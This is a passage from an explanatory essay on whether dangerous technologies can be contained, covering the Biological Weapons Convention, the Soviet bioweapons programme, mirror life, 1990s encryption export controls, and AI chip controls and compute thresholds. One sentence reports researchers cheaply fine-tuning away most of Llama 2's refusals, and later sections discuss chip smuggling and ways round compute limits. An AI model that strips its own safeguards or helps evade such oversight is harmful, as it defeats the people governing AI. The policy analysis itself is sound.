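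Imperiale and Casadevall consider the convention a success because it has 188 member states and there was no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in its first fifty years. The treaty probably helped prevent such attacks, but germs are also awkward weapons because they act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side.

### The Soviet programme

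The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Soviet leaders decided between 1969 and 1971 to start a second programme that would use genetic engineering. They were planning new weapons while their diplomats negotiated the ban on biological weapons. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and some biologists promoted the military uses of genetic engineering to get support for the field.

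Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business. Ken Alibek, one of its deputy directors, later estimated that about 60,000 people worked in the whole programme at its peak. The programme's project to develop weapons against people, codenamed Ferment, had begun before the Asilomar conference. Fredrickson's list of participants includes five Soviet scientists, and at the end of the conference a spokesman for the Soviet delegation said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

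The programme came to light slowly. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, an American biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, at first found that explanation plausible. In the 1990s he and his colleagues showed that the victims had been downwind of a military laboratory. The best evidence came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. That same year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had broken the convention and ordered it to stop.

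Western governments had suspected a Soviet programme earlier, but it took about 17 years for a senior insider to reveal its scale. The Soviet documents remain classified, Russian officials again deny that the programme was offensive, and the military institutes are still closed to outsiders. Zilinskas thinks Russia might start another programme.

The lack of inspections also made it harder for countries to show that they were complying. In the late 1960s the United States ran a deception campaign that falsely suggested it had a secret biological weapons programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the campaign may have strengthened the Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. Soviet leaders had no good way to check that the United States had given up its weapons, though inspectors might not have changed their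 minds.

### The failure of the 2001 talks

After the Soviet programme came to light, the convention's members tried to add a verification system. They began negotiating in 1995 and by 2001 had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. A new international organisation would have run the system.

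The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiators argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American biodefence work and the trade secrets of drug companies. Several other governments disliked parts of the draft, but most wanted to keep negotiating. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks never recovered.

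The American objection had some merit, since a visit to a vaccine factory could easily miss an illegal project or create false confidence. But inspections can produce useful evidence. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. Those inspectors had extraordinary powers because Iraq had just lost a war. The visits in the 2001 draft would have been much weaker, although they could at least have given governments specific discrepancies to ask about.

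In December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science. He thinks AI and advances in biotechnology are making the means of developing biological weapons easier to obtain (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures should also cover threats to farming and equipment.

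### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Later generations can inherit such changes. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit had said it would be irresponsible to make such changes before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had broadly agreed to it. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but none stopped him or warned the public.

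Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019. That year 18 researchers, including Berg, called for a worldwide moratorium on using edited embryos to start pregnancies. Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter with Berg, thought a formal moratorium would be too rigid. Governments never agreed on one, though China made such experiments a crime and many other countries already banned them. US start-ups have since raised money to research the technique, and in November 2026 South African academics were discussing whether their country should ever allow it.

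He Jiankui's experiment shows the limits of a professional norm. At Asilomar, the research community needed cooperation from laboratories that mostly depended on public money and their colleagues' good opinion. By 2018, gene editing was cheap and widespread, and one ambitious scientist could ignore his colleagues. But the norm survived. Researchers treated him as having broken it, and few have tried to follow his example.

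### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against making "mirror life", according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each, such as right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against it. Predators of ordinary bacteria might not be able to digest it either.

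Nobody has made a mirror organism, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. Some of them had been working towards one but stopped because of the risk. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror life unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe, and that funders not fund attempts.

Researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss the warning, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Mirror life was also one of three topics at an expert meeting in Amsterdam organised by NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" with the description in the title, but also reports that preventing mirror life is harder than it sounds.

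Individual mirror molecules are useful, and might make better medicines because the body breaks them down more slowly. But research on them can also bring a mirror organism closer, so scientists have to decide where to stop. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some want to ban the research and others want to restrict it heavily. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) describes a possible way to detect mirror organisms. Detection would help governments enforce a ban, but it might come too late if a mirror organism were already spreading.

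### Lessons for the AI debate

People who think AI can be contained have a good example in the 1974 pause. Scientists gave up valuable experiments before anyone had been hurt, which Collingridge thought societies find difficult. They then relaxed the rules as they learned more, so being too cautious only slowed research for a few years.

The example is weaker as evidence that the safeguards worked. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, compared Asilomar with efforts to make AI safe and concluded that the hazards the scientists feared were close to non-existent. The weakened *E. coli* was also hardier than its designers believed. In Grace's hypothetical, organisms escape about once a month and precautions halve the chance. The precautions would prevent half the illness if each escape caused a stomach ache, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, they would delay that by only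 about a month. Yampolskiy similarly argues that partial safety is not enough for superintelligence.

Grace also found it unclear whether the scientists would have stopped the research permanently if it had looked more dangerous, because they wanted to continue their experiments and avoid outside regulation. AI companies that pause voluntarily have the same conflict of interest, with much more money at stake.

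Those who doubt that AI can be contained can point to the Soviet programme. The Soviet government helped write the ban on biological weapons and then broke it on an industrial scale, and its rivals had no reliable way to find out. An AI agreement without verification could fail in the same way. Still, the Soviet case is evidence only against unverified promises between rivals, and Suleyman's ten steps include audits partly for that reason.

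Yampolskiy wants an agreement never to build superintelligence, and the closest precedent is mirror life. His advice to keep narrow AI and give up superintelligence resembles the proposal to keep mirror molecules and give up mirror organisms, and both require people to decide how far the useful research can go. So far biologists have shown that experts can turn against their own project while it is still hypothetical. But nobody was close to making mirror bacteria, and no country or company expected to become rich or powerful from them, whereas companies expect both from AI.

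### Five questions about biology

Controlling biology means controlling living samples, ordinary laboratory equipment and skill. Genetic sequences also exist as files that anyone can copy. Dangerous samples can be locked up, but the equipment has too many legitimate uses for a ban to be practical.

Far more people can do genetic engineering now than in 1974, but making an effective weapon is still much harder than altering a bacterium. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks in the 1990s failed. Guterres's warning about AI is relevant because lack of skill has been one of the main barriers to making such weapons.

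Outsiders have often discovered breaches too late. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for many years before insiders exposed it, and the public learned about the gene-edited babies only after they were born.

Most of those who held back gave up little. The biologists of 1974 lost some months of work on certain experiments, the United States kept its nuclear weapons when it renounced biological ones, and parents can usually avoid passing on a serious genetic disease by screening embryos.

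A microbe can escape containment even though it cannot plan. In 1937 a Soviet weapons researcher, Abram Berlin, caught plague during an experiment and travelled to Moscow before he had any symptoms. He infected two other people, and all three died. Health officials stopped the outbreak by acting quickly.

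## Encryption software and the export controls of the 1990s

In the 1990s the US government used export controls to try to keep strong encryption software from spreading abroad. The controls kept strong encryption out of many commercial products for years before they eventually failed. Even so, people often cite the attempt as proof that nobody can contain software, because anyone who has a program can easily copy it.

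### Why encryption counted as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, but each extra binary digit, or bit, in the key doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could crack one in about a month. The same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years for a 56-bit key. For most of the twentieth century, almost only armies and spies used serious encryption, so the US government classed it as a munition. Officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their communications from American intelligence.

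Exporters of encryption software needed a licence from the State Department, which usually refused if the software used keys longer than 40 bits, although it made exceptions for banks. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, though they did not expect the controls to work for ever. They also wanted to use licence applications to learn about new products and influence their design.

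Civilian researchers had already made the delay harder to maintain. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, a method that lets strangers communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. Diffie later became a leading critic of the export controls. When he and Landau wrote their history, both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that wanted to sell its products abroad.

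### Phil Zimmermann and PGP

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. Zimmermann sent the program to a couple of friends on 5 June, and it was on the internet the next day. People in other countries soon had copies.

US customs agents contacted Zimmermann in February 1993, and federal prosecutors spent three years investigating whether he had broken the export law. The maximum sentence was 51 months in prison, Arthur reported in The Independent. Zimmermann maintained he had not put the program on the internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). In January 1996 the prosecutors dropped the case without charging anyone.

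By then volunteers had released a better version in ten languages. Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, recalls that the investigation made PGP more popular. He also writes that Robert Morris, a retired official of the National Security Agency (NSA), told him in 2004 that the agency had been particularly worried because PGP came with its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The NSA feared that many programmers would learn from it how to build strong encryption.

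### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise that would give the public strong encryption but still let the police listen to calls. Government engineers had designed a chip called Clipper that manufacturers could build into telephone equipment. According to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), each device would have two spare keys, stored in separate databases. To listen to a drug smuggler's calls, the police would get a court order, present it to both keyholders and combine the two keys. Nobody had to use Clipper, but the government planned to buy many of the devices and hoped other buyers would follow.

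Few people outside the government liked Clipper. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from a think tank that favours strong encryption, reports that only two of 320 public comments supported it. Diffie objected that public-key cryptography had removed the need to trust a third party with one's keys, and that Clipper would bring that need back. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code the government held the keys to.

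In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the police access. Each Clipper call carried a block of data that the police needed to find the right keys, and the receiving chip was supposed to reject calls without a valid block. But the chip checked the block with only a 16-bit checksum. A user could therefore generate random blocks until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then use Clipper's strong encryption without the police being able to listen.

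The administration then offered companies looser export rules if they built similar systems into their software and left spare keys with approved keyholders. Companies and many members of Congress disliked this too. In 1997 a group of prominent cryptographers warned that such systems would be less secure and more expensive than ordinary encryption. Blaze's discovery embarrassed the government, but Clipper would probably have failed anyway, because using it was voluntary and people could already get PGP, which was free and gave the police no access.

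### Source code, books and the First Amendment

The US government applied different rules to the same code on paper and on disk. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked to export the book *Applied Cryptography*, which includes the source code of encryption programs, and a floppy disk containing the same code. The State Department let him export the book but restricted the disk. MIT Press later published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government did not challenge it. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a printed copy of a newer version's code and rebuilt the program from it.

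Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written Snuffle, an encryption program whose source code filled less than four printed pages. He wrote it partly to protest that the government restricted encryption but not hash functions, which turn any input into a short code of fixed length. He wanted to show that anyone could easily turn a hash function into an encryption program. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the code or even his academic paper about it, though it later said the paper was exempt.

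Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations. She found the licensing rules unconstitutional because officials could refuse almost any application or delay a decision indefinitely, and did not have to defend their decisions before a judge. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that exporting encryption code is more like supplying a tool than speaking, because most people want the code for what it does and have no interest in reading it.

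The case left open whether code is speech, although people sometimes remember it as settling the question. The court withdrew its opinion a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein continued to challenge the new rules, but a judge ruled in 2003 that he lacked standing to sue, according to Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In a similar case in 2000, a different appeals court ruled that the US Constitution protects source code.

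Even Fletcher's opinion left open whether the same protection covers object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Her reasoning might not protect the weights of an AI model, which are even less like something a person writes to explain an idea.

### Why the government gave way

By the late 1990s the export controls were costing American companies more and achieving less. Researchers at George Washington University counted over 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in June 1999. Businesses needed encryption to trade over the internet, and European governments became more interested in encryption after learning of Echelon, an American-led surveillance network that intercepted commercial communications.

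Diffie and Landau also point to open-source software, which loose groups of programmers in many countries write and share freely. Licensing works best when officials can hold a single manufacturer responsible for a product. The armed forces also wanted change because they hoped to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but manufacturers were keeping its encryption weak so that they could export it.

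The government retreated in stages. In 1996 it moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list and offered to let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems with spare keys. It dropped that condition two years later. By September 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to remove most of the remaining limits, and the bill was heading for a vote there. Vice President Al Gore then announced that the government would make similar changes itself, which let it keep control of the details.

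Under the rules of January 2000, companies could export most retail encryption products of any key length after a single review. Programmers could put free source code online if they notified the government. Sales to foreign governments still faced tighter controls.

### Did the controls work?

The Internet Hall of Fame draws the usual lesson, that the government changed the rules once it was "painfully obvious that software couldn't be contained like rocket motors". PGP could not be contained, because even if prosecutors had sent Zimmermann to prison, they could not have removed his program from computers in other countries.

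The lesson fits commercial products less well. Diffie and Landau opposed the controls, but they conclude that the United States used them successfully for forty of fifty years to prevent the widespread use of cryptography. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making two versions of a product was expensive, so many companies sold the version with weak encryption everywhere, and the export rules weakened encryption inside the United States as well. Unlike PGP's anonymous distributors, a company such as Microsoft could not ignore the rules, because it needed licences to keep selling abroad.

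The controls probably caused only part of the delay. For much of those forty years few civilians needed encryption, and Diffie and Landau also blame weak demand and the difficulty of building encryption into existing systems. PGP was free throughout the 1990s, yet most people never used it. Still, officials had wanted to slow the spread of strong encryption, and the policy did that better than its reputation suggests. Suleyman wants to gain time in much the same way with controls on AI hardware, but Yampolskiy thinks a delay would not be enough.

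The delay also left security flaws. In 2015 researchers found that many phones and websites still supported the weak encryption that companies had created for export in the 1990s. In an attack called FREAK, someone intercepting a connection could force it to use the old encryption, break the key within hours and steal passwords. Economic losses are harder to establish. A 1998 study predicted that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, but the government lifted most of them before anyone could test the forecast.

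### Did the predicted harm come about?

Some of the harm that officials feared from encryption did happen. Criminals use encrypted messages that police often can't read, even with a warrant. But investigators have found ways around the encryption. In 2020 French and Dutch police planted malware on phones from EncroChat, a network popular with drug traffickers, and read millions of messages.

The intelligence agencies did not lose their ability to monitor communications, either. Edward Snowden's leaks showed in 2013 that the NSA was still collecting them on an enormous scale. In a 2005 revision of their paper, Diffie and Landau wrote that there was no evidence that encryption had played a role in the intelligence failures before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The public record may understate the harm, though, because agencies seldom disclose what they could not read.

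Encryption has also prevented a lot of harm. Online banking and shopping depend on it, and Zimmermann writes that PGP helped to safely evacuate 8,000 civilians during the Kosovo conflict. The world coped well with the failure of these controls partly because encryption mostly protects people, so that outcome is no reason to expect the world to cope as well with the spread of a more dangerous technology.

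Governments still want access to encrypted messages and files. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering new British users its strongest protection for cloud backups after the British government reportedly demanded access. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* reports that EU negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, from a planned law against child sexual abuse material (anoni.net, December 2026). The European Commission's original proposal covered them.

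Canadian senators are considering a bill on police access to communications. According to *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026), the government says the bill requires no "backdoors", meaning built-in ways around encryption, and would let companies refuse demands that would create a systemic weakness. Kolaja and Maheshwari (2026) explain in *Open letter from European civil society organisations on encryption and privacy threats* that critics want the bill's surveillance requirements removed. In *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote*, Mullin (2026) warns that the US Congress may attach a bill threatening encrypted messaging to its annual defence legislation. These measures are aimed mainly at companies, which governments can fine or sue, and would not recall the free encryption software that people already have.

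### The five questions for encryption

Controlling encryption meant controlling files and a skill, which programmers could learn from a published paper or from PGP's source code.

A single programmer with a home computer could write strong encryption software, and by 1999 companies in nearly 70 countries were making or selling it. The comparison with AI is limited mainly because PGP could be written and run on almost any computer, whereas training a leading model takes scarce hardware that governments can restrict before there is any file to copy. The comparison fits open-weight models better, because once a developer releases one, anyone can copy it as freely as people copied PGP.

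Officials could easily see breaches of the export controls, since PGP's distributors posted the program in public. But this did not help them, because by the time they could respond, people abroad already had it.

At first, companies that accepted the export limits lost little business, because they had few foreign customers for encryption. As the internet grew, they stood to lose far more business to foreign competitors whom American officials could not regulate. Their customers also gave up some security.

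Encryption software does not act on its own. PGP spread because people chose to copy it, so its history is not evidence of whether anyone could contain software that copied itself.

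## AI chips and model weights

Unlike writing encryption software, training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for months. People who think society can contain AI therefore put a lot of their hope in controlling chips. But this mostly limits who can train a model, not who can copy it, and developers need fewer chips every year to reach the same level of capability.

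### Why optimists look to hardware

The most advanced chips depend on a few companies. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest patterns. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to make most of the world's leading AI chips, including those Nvidia designs in California. Three companies make nearly all the fast memory these chips use. The United States and a few allies can therefore make it hard for a buyer to get advanced chips in bulk, at least until someone builds a rival supply chain, as China is trying to do.

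Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. Researchers measure the size of a training run in operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a chip many developers have used for training, can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations would keep about 29,000 H100s busy for 100 days. Those chips would draw around 20 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is roughly as much as 17,000 American homes.

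The leading data centres are far bigger than that. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page of research summaries, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Satellites can photograph such sites, and power companies know who their largest customers are. But inspectors would have to look beyond the famous laboratories, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025.

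### US export controls in late 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly since. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026 his administration tightened the controls.

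Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could often rent time on one in another country. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the export controls, issued a rule to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains the main changes, which took effect on 19 November:

- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.
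- They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

Data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off the affected customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which reports the findings of the chip research firm of that name. The firm had already counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled because of the rule. It thinks Chinese laboratories may respond by training models in China and running them on chips abroad.

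### Smuggled chips

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his opening statement, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, listed smuggling, middlemen in third countries and remote access as ways around the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

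Even the manufacturer can struggle to find out where its chips are. Nvidia inspected the data centres of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, and stopped selling to it in June 2025. Huang testified that Megaspeed seemed not to want the inspectors to look at some of the boxes. He also said he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, and that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would do so. Nvidia has since introduced Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help locate its chips. Smugglers have a strong incentive to block such a tool, so its effectiveness depends largely on whether anyone investigates chips that stop reporting.

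Estimates of how many restricted chips have reached China vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled there in 2024. More recently, SemiAnalysis said that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be about a million chips. This is one firm's estimate, but if it is even roughly right, 3% of those chips in one place could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 100 days.

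The controls still hinder Chinese developers. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. Smuggled chips are likely to cost more and arrive less predictably, and their owners can't openly ask Nvidia for support. Controls on encryption in the 1990s also slowed companies down, even though they leaked badly.

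### Monitoring large training runs

Export controls are meant to keep chips away from particular countries, so they would not stop an American company from training a superintelligence in Texas. An international limit would have to cover everyone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes how one might work.

Countries would agree on a maximum size for training runs. An international register would track each advanced chip from the factory to its owner, and sellers would have to check who their customers were. The chips would enforce part of the agreement. Some might stop working unless a regulator renewed their licence, while others might exchange data quickly only with a fixed group of chips, so that nobody could secretly link thousands together. Inspectors would audit the supply chain and the data centres' computing records.

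The proposal comes from supporters of a pause, and one of its authors works for PauseAI, which campaigns for one. They admit that some of the hardware isn't ready and that governments may not be willing. Chips that companies have already bought have no such limits built in, so inspectors would have to find them and watch them by other means, or wait years for them to wear out.

### Models that nobody can recall

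A trained model is much easier to move than the chips that trained it. The weights of DeepSeek's R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, take up about 700 gigabytes and fit on one portable drive. A single server with eight high-end chips can run the model.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but it couldn't remove those that people had already saved. Other developers publish their weights, so users can run and alter the models without stealing them. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues used one chip and less than $200 to remove most of the refusals from a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to turn down harmful requests.

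How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. In November 2024 Epoch AI found a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests, four months after OpenAI previewed o1. By October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind.

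These comparisons rely on benchmarks, and a developer can tune a model to do well on them, so the real gap may be wider. But even a gap of a year would be short compared with the decades over which governments have limited nuclear weapons. Even if a leading company guards a dangerous model perfectly, other people may soon be able to download one that is equally capable. American law can't stop a developer in China from releasing such a model.

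### What sixfold progress does to a threshold

Better algorithms and training data let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power, or a higher capability with the same amount. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this software progress. To measure it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale.

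To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing, they then looked at families of models that Meta had trained in the same way but at different sizes. They assumed that capability = k × log(operations) + b, where k is how much capability rises with computing and b is the quality of the methods. On average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The number of operations needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

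If that rate continues, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would become cheaper as follows:

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 |

A treaty banning training runs above 10^25 operations would rule out the model in the first row today. After about 15 months, a developer could train an equally capable model without breaking the treaty. Law-abiding developers could also keep improving their models, because 10^26 operations in three years' time would achieve what takes 2 × 10^28 today. To keep capability constant, regulators would have to divide the limit by six every year. Inspections would at first cover only sites with tens of thousands of chips, but would eventually extend to universities and medium-sized companies.

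The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold one, depending on which of Meta's model families they used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold, and calculates that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. At that slower rate, the capability in the table would take 3.7 × 10^24 operations after three years, and a limit of 10^25 would last about two years. Followers may also do better than any of these rates suggest, because they can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, and Ho and colleagues excluded models trained this way.

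This problem already affects existing laws. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than that, including some of the most capable in the world. He wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his conclusion that computing is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

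Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to use a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs instead. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the higher threshold had left the attack on Hugging Face outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

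David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations is about 100 times below the leading models and would burden small developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The burden is a fair concern, since a large company can afford compliance staff more easily than a start-up can. But Kaplan's disclosure weakens Sacks's comparison with the leading models, because a model can evidently be at the frontier with far fewer than 10^27 operations.

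Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering a threshold whenever a model achieves a given score on a broad set of tests with less computing than before. This is sensible, but regulators would learn of the improvement only after someone had made it. Regulators would also need companies to reveal how much computing they used, which most companies keep secret.

### Why the leaders still need chips

Kaplan's figures alarmed some supporters of an international agreement. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the opening comment calls them "really bad news" for plans that depend on monitoring chips. Another commenter points out that secret projects would be easier to run than those plans assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

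Vladimir Nesov replied there that Kaplan was describing most Claude models, not all. Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations. If the most dangerous capabilities first appear in the largest models, a limit on large training runs could still delay them until the cheaper versions in the table became possible.

Researchers also use chips to test ideas before the final training run begins. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. In this model, if a government cut a laboratory's research computing to a quarter and labour stayed the same, progress would fall to about 54% of its former rate. Limits on chips might therefore slow the improvements that make thresholds go out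 of date.

There is also evidence against this. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations behind two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing used to develop each. About half would have been possible with only eight H100 chips. He concluded that limits on computing alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, this count gives small tricks and major advances equal weight, and Barnett found that the computing needed for innovations that used significant resources doubled each year.

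Chips also limit what someone can do with a finished model. A thief may be able to run a stolen model on one server, but a company needs many more to serve millions of customers or run huge numbers of agents at once. Controls on chips can keep a follower's operations small even when they can't stop the follower from getting the model.

### Could someone build superintelligence on a laptop?

Yampolskiy has argued in interviews that building superintelligence gets cheaper every year and that eventually someone with a laptop will be able to do it. No law of physics obviously rules this out. The human brain uses about 20 watts, less than many laptops, although it works very differently from one.

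A good laptop might do 10^13 useful operations a second, or about 3 × 10^20 in a year. To train today's 10^26-operation model on it within a year, someone would need algorithms 300,000 times as efficient. If algorithmic efficiency keeps growing sixfold a year, that would take roughly seven years.

But the sixfold rate comes from large models, and progress looks much slower at the scale of a laptop. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or slightly less than twice as efficient each year. At that rate the laptop would need about 20 years, or somewhat less if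 laptops also got faster.

Part of the reason is that many improvements bring large gains only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. Someone with a laptop would gain very little from it.

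All of this concerns existing models. Nobody knows how many operations a superintelligence would take, or whether efficiency can keep improving for another 20 years. Yampolskiy's claim that a laptop will "eventually" be enough is therefore hard to refute, but current evidence doesn't suggest that this will happen soon. Large companies could also build a superintelligence long before a person with a laptop could. Laptops would become the main danger only if the world had already stopped the companies, so they are mostly a problem for the permanent ban that Yampolskiy wants.

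A limit on computing would still delay superintelligence. If superintelligence would take 10^29 operations with today's methods, and a treaty limited every training run to 10^26, algorithms would have to become 1,000 times as efficient to reach it. That would take about four years if efficiency grew sixfold a year, or six years if it grew threefold. Making the limit ten times stricter would add about 15 months at the faster rate and 25 months at the slower one. The delay would be shorter if enforcement were weak and longer if research slowed.

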